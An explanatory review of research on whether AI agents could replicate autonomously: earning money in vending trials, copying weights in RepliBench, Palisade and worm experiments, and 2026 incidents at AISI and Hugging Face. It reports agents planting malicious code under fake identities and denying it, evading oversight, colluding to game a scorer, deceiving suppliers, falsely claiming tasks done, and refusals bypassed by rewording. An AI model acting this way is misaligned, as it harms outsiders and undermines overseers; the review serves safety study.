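METR's *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defines an agent capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" as one that can, among other things, make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and use it to get more computing power. The agent need not be able to steal its own weights, because METR wanted a threshold that would still limit the risk if somebody else had leaked or stolen them. Part of METR's concern was that a large population of copies could do significant harm even with fairly simple attacks. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) lists resource acquisition among the main capabilities in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's threat models as well.

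Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that people discuss the danger of AI agents replicating and adapting on their own too little. In the post, an agent opens an account with a cloud provider, pays for a virtual machine, installs its weights there and starts a copy that can do the same. Segerie supposes that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models, costs $1 an hour to rent. An agent that can steadily earn more than that can pay for copies of itself, and their number grows roughly exponentially until something limits it. Removing them all would be very hard, because a single surviving copy could start the process again. Segerie gives a 60% chance that agents able to do this, and also to hide and resist shutdown, would cause a gradual and irreversible loss of control.

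Earning more than the rent is not quite enough, because somebody may shut a copy down before it has saved up for the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copy earns $1.50 an hour, pays $1 in rent and needs $100 to set up another copy. It takes 200 hours to save the money. If the detection half-life is *D* hours, the chance that the copy lasts that long is *q* = 2^(−200/*D*). The average number of new copies it pays for before somebody catches it is

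*q* + *q*² + *q*³ + … = *q* / (1 − *q*)

This is greater than 1, and the population grows, only if *q* is above one half. For that, the detection half-life *D* must be longer than the 200 hours a copy takes to pay for another. If *D* is 100 hours, each copy pays for a third of a successor on average, and the population dies out. If *D* is 14 days, Mandiant's median for ordinary intrusions, each copy pays for about two. The calculation favours the agents by assuming that catching one copy doesn't help anyone find the others.

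### Would such agents matter?

In the main reply under Segerie's post, a commenter argued that agents like these would be a minor threat unless they were superintelligent. They would live on the fringes of society and constantly have to resist attempts to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power, and if they grew big enough to spend large sums, they would have to deceive the police as well. The commenter was more worried about the millions of models that people deploy deliberately, some of them for sensitive work such as AI research. The commenter also said that researchers had introduced autonomous replication mainly as a benchmark, because it is easier to measure than other dangers and roughly correlates with them.

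Others in the discussion disagreed about how easily governments could cut off the computing power. One view was that crime is hard to stop but payments for computing are relatively easy to control. The reply was that suitable chips are scattered around the world and many sellers ask for little identification. One participant had just rented three machines, each with eight data-centre GPUs, without an identity check. Strict rules in the United States and its allies would still leave countries with looser ones. But the person who made this case in most detail conceded that governments could probably keep rogue agents away from most of the supply. Rogue agents could therefore be hard to eliminate but still operate on far too small a scale to compete with a large company.

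Rogue agents that fall behind the leading companies may still be dangerous, depending partly on what those companies do. If governments slowed AI development, rogue agents that kept improving would undermine the slowdown. The sceptics pointed out that a government able to organise a slowdown could presumably also restrict rogue agents' access to chips. Their opponents thought this would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the authorities can trace the employees of a human AI project, while a group of agents may have no employees.

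Hardware is a more immediate obstacle. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that a rogue frontier model would first have to steal or recreate its weights, and might then need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware than smaller models do. One participant in the forum discussion guessed that such a model's weights might take up five terabytes even when compressed, enough to fill eight to twelve machines with eight GPUs each. At Segerie's figure of $1 per GPU per hour, those machines would cost $64 to $96 an hour, or roughly $560,000 to $840,000 a year. A smaller model with downloadable weights would be much cheaper to run, but less capable.

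### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs, a company that tests whether AI agents can run businesses, measured how much money agents could make from a simulated vending machine in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate the machine. It had to find products, email wholesalers, set prices and instruct a second agent, which restocked the machine and collected the cash. A language model wrote the wholesalers' replies using information about real companies, and a formula calculated daily sales from prices, weather and other factors. Backlund and Petersson chose this business partly because many dangerous AI scenarios require an agent to acquire capital.

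Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing. It treated an order as delivered when it had not arrived, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. Every model had runs that went wrong, often after the same mistake about deliveries.

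GPT-4o mini sold far fewer items when it started with $100 instead of $500, because the daily fee left it less time to make a first purchase. An escaped agent that had to rent computing power and started with no money would be in an even worse position.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* made the simulated business harder to run. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods after a deal, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance after a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, averaged $8,018, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later averaged $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, about four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

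The best score has risen roughly linearly, by about $822 a month, while task horizons have grown exponentially, so a doubled horizon does not imply a doubled income. Business skill may still be improving as quickly as task horizons, since one vending machine can serve only so many customers.

Astra's profit is $1.71 per hour of the simulated year, which would satisfy Segerie's condition for a model that runs on one GPU. To rent the eight to twelve machines in the forum estimate, the agents would need about 37 to 56 businesses as profitable as Astra's. One cluster could manage many businesses at once, because a run uses at most about 100 million tokens, or about three per second of the simulated year. It would be harder to find dozens of real sites and people willing to supply and restock them.

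AI agents earn less when they compete with each other. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three new models each ran a business alone and then competed at the same location. GPT-6 Sol's average balance was 27% lower in competition, Grok 4.7's 25% lower and Claude Opus 5.5's 12% lower. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in an earlier contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it.

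All three models tested in September also deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. Some of this dishonesty probably raised their scores in the simulation, but a real supplier might sue or warn other suppliers, which could end the business.

Agents can find a larger business difficult to run even without dishonest suppliers. *AutoVend* (2026) asked five agents to run a network of machines from a shared warehouse, with a charge for every restocking visit. Four of the five did worse than a simple program that followed fixed stock-control rules.

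### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees, on the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs secretly posed as the wholesaler, and the agent's emails did not reach anyone outside the experiment. Andon Labs' staff also restocked the shop for an hourly fee.

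Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. Customers talked Claudius into numerous discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. After one employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days. It did refuse requests for harmful goods. Anthropic suspected that Claudius's training to be helpful had made it too willing to please customers.

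Anthropic's follow-up that December, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. One of the most useful changes was making it check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Customers may also account for some of the improvement, since Anthropic notes that its staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

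Employees had moved on to other tricks. One nearly got the shop to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which American law forbids. Another claimed, without evidence, that a department had voted for a particular name for the shop's new AI chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee had been elected to run the business.

The AI chief executive was supposed to prevent this sort of mistake. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it had many of the same blind spots. A rogue group of copies of one model could have this problem too, because a trick that works on one copy is likely to work on the rest.

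Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to outwit a similar system. Futurism reports that the agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and were financially ruined. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the machine into giving away its entire stock.

An agent did better against journalists in 2026. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 staff at Fortune tried to break an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead and requests for guns and marijuana. It also refused to shut itself down and hand control to a person, which was arguably right because the request came from a customer. But it lost track of several orders when dozens of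 requests came in at once, recorded some items as bought when they were not, and had to order everything the night before the conference. The two newsroom tests differed in too many ways to show how much agents had improved at resisting manipulation.

Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that he doubted humans could do much better than AI at running the office vending machine. Larger businesses have gone less well. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Luna struggled with staff schedules and kept ordering candles. In September, Slashdot relayed a local news report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Its rent alone is $7,500 a month, or $90,000 a year, six times the profit Astra made in the simulation.

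### Simulated and real counterparties

| Trial | Who the agent dealt with | What people provided |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Simulated suppliers and customers | $500 and a machine |
| Vending-Bench 2 | The same, with some dishonest suppliers and refund demands | $500 and a machine |
| Project Vend, first phase | Anthropic staff as customers, Andon Labs as wholesaler | Starting money, premises and restocking |
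| Project Vend, second phase | Anthropic staff, then newspaper reporters | Premises, restocking and a check on every purchase |
| San Francisco shop | The public and two full-time employees | Lease, funding and the employees' legal contracts |

Simulated suppliers let researchers compare dozens of models under the same conditions, but they use only tricks that the designers and a language model think of. Real customers in the newsroom tests adapted to what the agent did, as a security team would. They were also unusually hostile, even forging letters, so these tests probably exaggerate how quickly a normal business would lose its money. However, an agent with growing funds and no legal protection would be an attractive target for professional fraudsters, who have much more practice at deception than journalists.

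The trials provide the least evidence about whether an agent can obtain accounts. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic withheld access to payments so that the agent had to check with a person before buying anything. Andon Labs' founders signed the shop's lease, and the company formally employs the staff. The agents therefore never had to persuade a bank, a landlord or a cloud provider to deal with a customer that has no legal identity. RepliBench, a set of replication tests from AISI, examines identity checks separately.

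Instead of running a shop, a rogue agent could try remote work. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks. Clients who pay very little might accept lower-quality work. Crime is another possible source of income. Skill at breaking into networks may be more useful there, and it has improved much faster than skill at shopkeeping. An agent could even steal computing power instead of buying it. But victims have a reason to investigate, so these crimes would probably shorten the detection half-life, leaving the agent less time to pay for each new copy.

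## Can an AI agent copy itself and keep the copies running?

To run a copy of itself on a computer it has rented or stolen, an agent must move its weights there, install software that can run them, and give the copy a scaffold and instructions. The copy then has to survive restarts and any attempt by the machine's owner to remove it.

METR began testing for these abilities in 2023, when it gave four simple agents 12 tasks related to autonomous replication and adaptation. The agents completed only the easiest. AI companies wrote the danger into their safety policies but have since given it less weight. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Anthropic at first made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from the triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it into a research category, so it no longer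 delays model releases. Meanwhile, agents became much better at replication tests.

### Testing the parts

In 2025, AISI broke replication down into skills it could test one at a time. AISI's *RepliBench* describes the method. The researchers started with an agent replicating on the open internet and listed what it would have to be able to do. They then listed what each of those abilities would require, until they reached tasks small enough to set and score. They ended up with 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four domains:

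- obtaining weights, for example by copying them out of a server with security measures of varying strength;
- obtaining resources, for example by signing up for a cloud account, or passing an identity check with a fabricated ID card and a matching selfie;
- replicating onto new machines, including making copies that can make further copies;
- persistence, which means keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control.

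All the tasks ran in an isolated environment, and AISI used simulated cloud providers, payment processors and other outside services where it could. A simulated provider can require a new customer to enter a code sent by text message, but it has no fraud department that might review the account a week later.

AISI tested the tasks separately and never tested the whole chain. It reasons that an agent that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, while an agent that can do them all might still be unable to combine them. Even the negative conclusion depends on the agent's route, because failing a task, such as an identity check, rules out only the plans that include it. An agent whose model weights can be downloaded doesn't need to steal them, and one that breaks into other people's computers doesn't need a bank account.

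Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the seven models AISI tested. In 15 of the 20 task families, it had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it passed that threshold in nine families. Ten attempts is generous, since an agent with only a 7% chance per attempt would succeed at least once about half the time.

The models were good at tasks with a clear interface, such as navigating a cloud provider's website, choosing a machine of the right size and sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the identity check, often because it tried to draw the ID card from simple shapes. AISI expected this check to become easier soon because image generators had improved since it ran the tests. The models also struggled to steal weights from behind realistic defences and to set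 up copies that would keep running.

Some models failed for reasons that had little to do with ability. They claimed to have finished a task when they had done nothing, skipped parts that seemed unethical, or refused to continue after identifying the environment as simulated. A model less prone to skip steps or refuse on ethical grounds, or one trained not to, might have scored higher.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later results for 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The pattern across domains was much the same as before. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping access. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. An agent with a 60% chance in each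 of the four domains, and one try at each, would succeed in all four 13% of the time.

Over roughly the same period, the success rate of leading models on AISI's hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40%. Models have therefore become better at the individual steps of replication as their task horizons have grown, as one would expect if those steps are mostly ordinary technical work. But these RepliBench scores stop in the third quarter of 2025 and include none of the models that have since taken over AISI's simulated networks, so they are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now.

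### Breaking in and leaving a copy

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), the AI safety group Palisade Research tested a method of replication that involves no accounts or payments. An agent on one machine had to break into another, take the login details it found there and install a full copy of a model with its scaffold. Palisade counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests.

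Anthropic and OpenAI don't release their models' weights, so the Claude and GPT models had to copy an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead of themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33%. The open-weight models copied their own weights, and the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, also succeeded in 33% of runs.

| Model | Model it copied | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
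|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 58% | 33% |

All three Claude models almost always got into the target machine, so the improvement came from what they did afterwards. Opus 4.5 installed and started the copied model in 26 runs but got it to answer in only six. Opus 4.6, released three months later, got it to answer in 29 of 34 runs. Getting a large model to run on an unfamiliar machine is long, fiddly work in which one fault hides another. This is close to METR's idea of a long task, so a lengthening task horizon may be a fairly good guide to this part of replication.

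Palisade concludes that Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4, but the two models were given different tasks. Qwen3.6-27B had to copy a much smaller model that fits on one GPU, and a second agent took over the copying once the first had broken in. GPT-5.4 had to do everything in one session and copy a model that needs two GPUs. With 36 runs, its true success rate could also be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

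These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and left a working copy in 15% of all 82. Palisade found that the Qwen models' refusals were inconsistent and that rewording the task could get around them.

Palisade also let Qwen3.6-27B spread along a chain of rented computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave the agent on the Canadian machine one instruction and then left it alone. It broke into the next machine, installed itself and started the new copy, which did the same to the machine after that. Each target had a different weakness, and the instruction contained no information about how to exploit them. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the last copy was working when Palisade stopped the experiment.

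One completed chain shows this is possible, but not how often it would work. In repeated trials in containers, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time at the first target, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If the stages are independent, it would succeed at all three on the first try in about one in a thousand chains.

### Weak targets and heavy files

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. O'Reilly thought the results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Palisade's own account supports this criticism. Each target had a single, easily exploited weakness and none of the usual protections, such as a firewall or intrusion detection. Each also stored login details for the whole machine in a place where real websites rarely keep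 them. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack.

Copying a model also creates a lot of network traffic. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought that moving that much data around a monitored company network would look suspicious. One of them thought a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly copy itself because it needs so much hardware.

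*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* accepts that a defender could detect the copying in principle, but gives reasons why this may be hard in practice. The agents moved the files in several different ways and set up each copy differently, so there is no fixed pattern to look for. Large transfers are routine in companies that work with AI models. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the paper cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

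The point about routine transfers is the strongest of these, because the computers that can run a copied model mostly belong to organisations that move model files anyway. The ten-day figure is weaker because it describes human intruders, many of whom work hard to avoid detection and have no need to move 119 gigabytes or occupy an expensive chip that the owner wants.

In response to the complaint that its targets were weak, Palisade says that its contribution concerns what happens after the break-in, and that models are getting better at breaking in anyway. Later results support the second claim, since GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network in every completed run. But that network also had no defenders, and Astra didn't have to move a model through it.

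Palisade thinks a different obstacle matters most. Few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs, and an agent would have to find ones that it could both reach and break into. Palisade didn't test whether an agent could do this. Its director, Jeffrey Ladish, nonetheless told The Guardian that we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Copying on that scale is easier to imagine for a model that fits on one GPU than for the largest models, which Live Science's expert had in mind.

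### Fifteen television boxes

If the shortage of GPUs is the main obstacle, an agent that didn't need them would be harder to contain. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether small models could spread across cheap household devices, and concluded that this may be only months away. The study has several experiments, and much of the argument about it concerns how they fit together.

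In one experiment, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and used them to run a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. No single box had enough memory for the model, so each ran a small piece of it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second. If the model also read at that speed, it would need 74 days to get through the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows for a single hacking task. The experiment shows that such devices can host a model of this size, but it did not test whether the model could install itself there, because Zhou and Freeman themselves divided it among the boxes.

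Smaller models run faster but make more mistakes. Saxton (2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*) ran a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap single-board computer with as much memory as one of the television boxes. The model generated about 13 tokens a second, but when Saxton gave it a list of three household devices and told it to refuse requests for anything else, it produced a command to switch on a nonexistent garage light.

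In another experiment, a model with nine billion parameters got a different small model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. Ordinary malware, by contrast, cannot work out how to use an unfamiliar device. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, says that the model succeeded 45% of the time in the first of six generations. When later generations inherited notes on what had gone wrong, they succeeded 61% to 84% of the time. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, made no difference, because the small model could not form useful questions.

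The agents improved in this way without any further training, but a failed installation cost them nothing and nobody deleted their notes.

Zhou and Freeman ran the only experiment that covered the whole cycle. They set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, rather than using real household devices, and cut them off from the internet. They then placed a worm, a malicious program that spreads between computers by itself, on one of the machines. An agent had to find the other machines, get into them, and set up a working model on each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller models could do many of the steps but failed when they had to combine them. GPT-5.2-Codex failed in the same way on Irregular's multi-stage attacks.

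In these trials, GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, rather than a copy of itself. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 ran throughout on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. The devices were also easy to get into because each had an open connection that required no login, which is why Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success.

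Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system project Rocky Linux, said the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate what the headline claimed. His reasons include that the researchers' own software launched the agents and that the instructions explicitly told the agents to spread (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

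The most serious problem is that the worm in Zhou and Freeman's full test relied on a separate server running GLM-5.2. Turning off that server would have stopped the worm, even though Zhou and Freeman warn that nobody could stop a worm of this kind by switching off a single machine. The researchers disclosed this, and Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Their warning therefore depends on a forecast that, if small models keep improving at their past rate, one with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman call the date a rough estimate. Even if the forecast is right, a model of that size would still need about 15 television boxes. It would also have to divide itself among them without help while running at 0.39 tokens a second, which no one has yet shown a model doing.

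A successful worm might be hard to remove but have little computing power. 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' calculation that a network as large as Kimwolf, which has more than two million hijacked devices, could host about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. Their combined output would equal that of only about 40 data-centre GPUs, or five ordinary eight-GPU machines. The worm would also spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days, and at three days per doubling it would take about nine weeks to get from one device to two million.

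Defenders would have some time to respond, and an internet provider can easily spot a television box that suddenly sends gigabytes of data. Defenders could also stop the worm without cleaning every device, because it dies out if each infected device infects fewer than one other on average. Rules such as Britain's ban on weak default passwords could therefore help even if many devices remained vulnerable.

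### Worms that think on captured machines

University researchers had already built a worm that works without the separate server. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that runs open-weight models on the machines it takes over and uses those models to plan its next attacks. Machines that can't run a model still help the worm reach other machines. In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) calls the worm a self-sustaining virus.

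Older worms exploited weaknesses that their makers had chosen in advance. WannaCry, which disrupted infrastructure in 150 countries in 2017, used just one, so computers with the relevant update were safe. The new worm works out a separate attack for each machine, so no single update would stop it. The researchers released it on an isolated network of Linux, Windows and smart devices with weaknesses common in companies, according to their website, CleverHans. The experiment answers the objection about where the model runs, though the worm still needs some machines powerful enough to run it.

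Some agents can copy themselves without copying a model. OpenClaw, a free program for running personal AI agents, stores what makes each agent distinctive in roughly 50 kilobytes of text and sends its requests to a model hosted elsewhere. An agent like this could copy itself instantly, without noticeable traffic. But it would depend on whoever runs the model, and a company that recognised the requests could cut off every copy at once. An agent that also copies the model's weights avoids that dependence, but it generates more traffic and needs suitable hardware.

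In nearly all of this research, people told the agents to spread. The results therefore show what agents can do when instructed, which is enough to raise concern about criminals using them, but they are weak evidence of whether an agent would try to replicate without being told to. Evidence on that question is mixed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which over half the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running, but AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

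ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes several agents on one virtual machine, each told to translate the same system into a different programming language. None knew that the others existed. Their changes kept conflicting, and within four hours they wrote self-replicating malware and used it against each other. They also disabled user accounts, ended processes that other models were using and tried to hide their code. Self-replicating malware is far simpler than a self-replicating model because it needs neither weights nor GPUs. But nobody had asked the agents to write it, and they did so in response to opposition.

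### How long a copy has to last

A population of copies can grow even if most attempts to make a new one fail, provided each copy lasts long enough to keep trying. Suppose an attempt takes an hour and succeeds with probability *p*, and a copy has a chance *q* of getting through any given hour without being caught. The average number of new copies it makes before somebody removes it is

*p* × *q* / (1 − *q*)

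The population grows only if this number is above 1, which requires *q* to be greater than 1 / (1 + *p*). With Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33%, *q* has to be above 75%, so the detection half-life has to be at least 2.4 hours. With Opus 4.6's 81%, a half-life of 70 minutes would be enough. With the 6% that Qwen3.5-122B achieved at its third target, the half-life would have to be about 12 hours.

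All of these are much shorter than the 14 days that Mandiant reports for ordinary intrusions. If detection took that long, each copy with a 33% success rate would make about 160 more, and the agents would run out of suitable machines long before defenders made much difference. If automated monitoring raised an alarm within minutes and someone acted on it, the population would die out. Like the calculation for copies that pay rent, this one favours the agents. It also assumes that they always have another weak target and that failed attempts alert nobody.

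The replication tests can be used to estimate *p* but not *q*, because none of them tested whether copies could survive attempts to remove them. Palisade switched off its last copy itself, and Zhou and Freeman counted the devices their worm had reached, not how many it could hold against someone trying to clean them. The closest evidence comes from tests of persistence without replication. Standard security controls sharply reduced agents' success in CyberPersistBench, and METR doubted in the spring that a rogue deployment could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

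| Study | Link in the chain | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| RepliBench (AISI) | Obtaining weights and resources, copying and persistence, each tested separately | Simulated identity checks and fixed security measures |
| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* | Breaking in, copying a model and repeating the process | None |
| Zhou and Freeman, television boxes | Running a model on cheap devices | None |
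| Zhou and Freeman, imitation devices | Finding machines, getting in, installing a small model and spreading further | None, and no login required |
| Guan and colleagues | Breaking into varied machines and using them to run the worm's own model | No active defenders reported |
| ThaiCERT | Writing malware that copies itself | Other agents, by accident |

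## What happened when AI agents acted against real people and systems?

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly went beyond their assigned tasks and acted against companies and individuals who had not agreed to take part. These incidents lack the controls of a planned experiment, but the opposition was real because the people affected could refuse, complain, investigate or cut off access. How much each incident shows about adversarial conditions depends on what the agent was trying to do, who noticed and how quickly, and what stopped it.

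### A stranger's open-source project

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that AI agents took on the live internet in late July, while AISI was comparing one of its cyber ranges with a new one. AISI had given seven models a hacking challenge, and the actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, took 17 of the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

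That agent was trying to solve the challenge. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent mistook two real software developers for part of the exercise because of coincidental matches in what it found online. It then tried to add malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used one to vouch for the code. It also sent messages and files directly to real people.

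Another GitHub user flagged the code as malicious. The agent denied doing anything wrong, replaced the code with a new malicious version and publicly claimed to have corrected a mistake. A human maintainer refused to approve the code. One member of the public opened it, but suspected it was malicious and used an isolated environment.

AISI found out separately on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The agent had used that network to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

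The hour covers only the response to the alert. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, up to three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

AISI had deliberately made the setup permissive. It gave the agents internet access to download tools, switched off the model developers' misuse filters, and did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents in other runs had the instructions they needed and still went beyond the task. AISI can't say when the agent understood that its actions were real. In one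 passage of its reasoning, the agent judged it more likely that GitHub was "genuinely real", but it kept treating the developers as part of the scenario. AISI has found no resulting harm.

The run with Sol adds evidence on whether agents can open accounts, which earlier trials hardly tested. Sol registered with six companies whose services give a computer a public web address or route internet traffic to it, and passed four checks meant to keep automated programs out. Its attack then failed because of a technical mismatch, not because any of the companies had noticed.

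### The Hugging Face intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on a benchmark called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave each other messages on a shared server. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

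Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their shared aim was to fool the program that scored the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI's first statement (2026) had described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the solutions.

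OpenAI had several chances to stop this:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the messages and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the shared server, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' access and blocked the weaknesses they knew about.
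- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. A day later, agents were back on the internet through a different weakness.
- On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, another alert led to a wider investigation. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack the next day.

Between the last two of these dates, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data, not knowing that its own models were responsible.

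Under the detection formula, an agent is finished once someone catches it. But in this case, the defenders saw the agents, repaired the damage and restarted the agents during the 23 days between the first monitoring alert and the discovery that connected the events. The repair on 5 July held for about a day after the evaluations resumed. Wijk and colleagues' account suggests that the agents recovered so quickly partly because they shared what they learned. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

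Hugging Face had a security team and AI-assisted monitoring, so its network came closest to being actively defended among those in these incidents. The agents got into its production systems on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator control over several groups of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, reports that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Detection within days is faster than Mandiant's median of 14 days for ordinary intrusions, but it was still much too slow to prevent the takeover.

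The agents were also neither stealthy nor efficient. Fortune (2026) reports that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. Failures rarely set the agents back because nobody acted on them in time, so the agents could keep trying much as they would in a sandbox. The long record of failures later helped the defenders. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, but it had to use the open-weight model GLM-5.2 because the filters on commercial models mistook its requests for an attacker's and blocked them.

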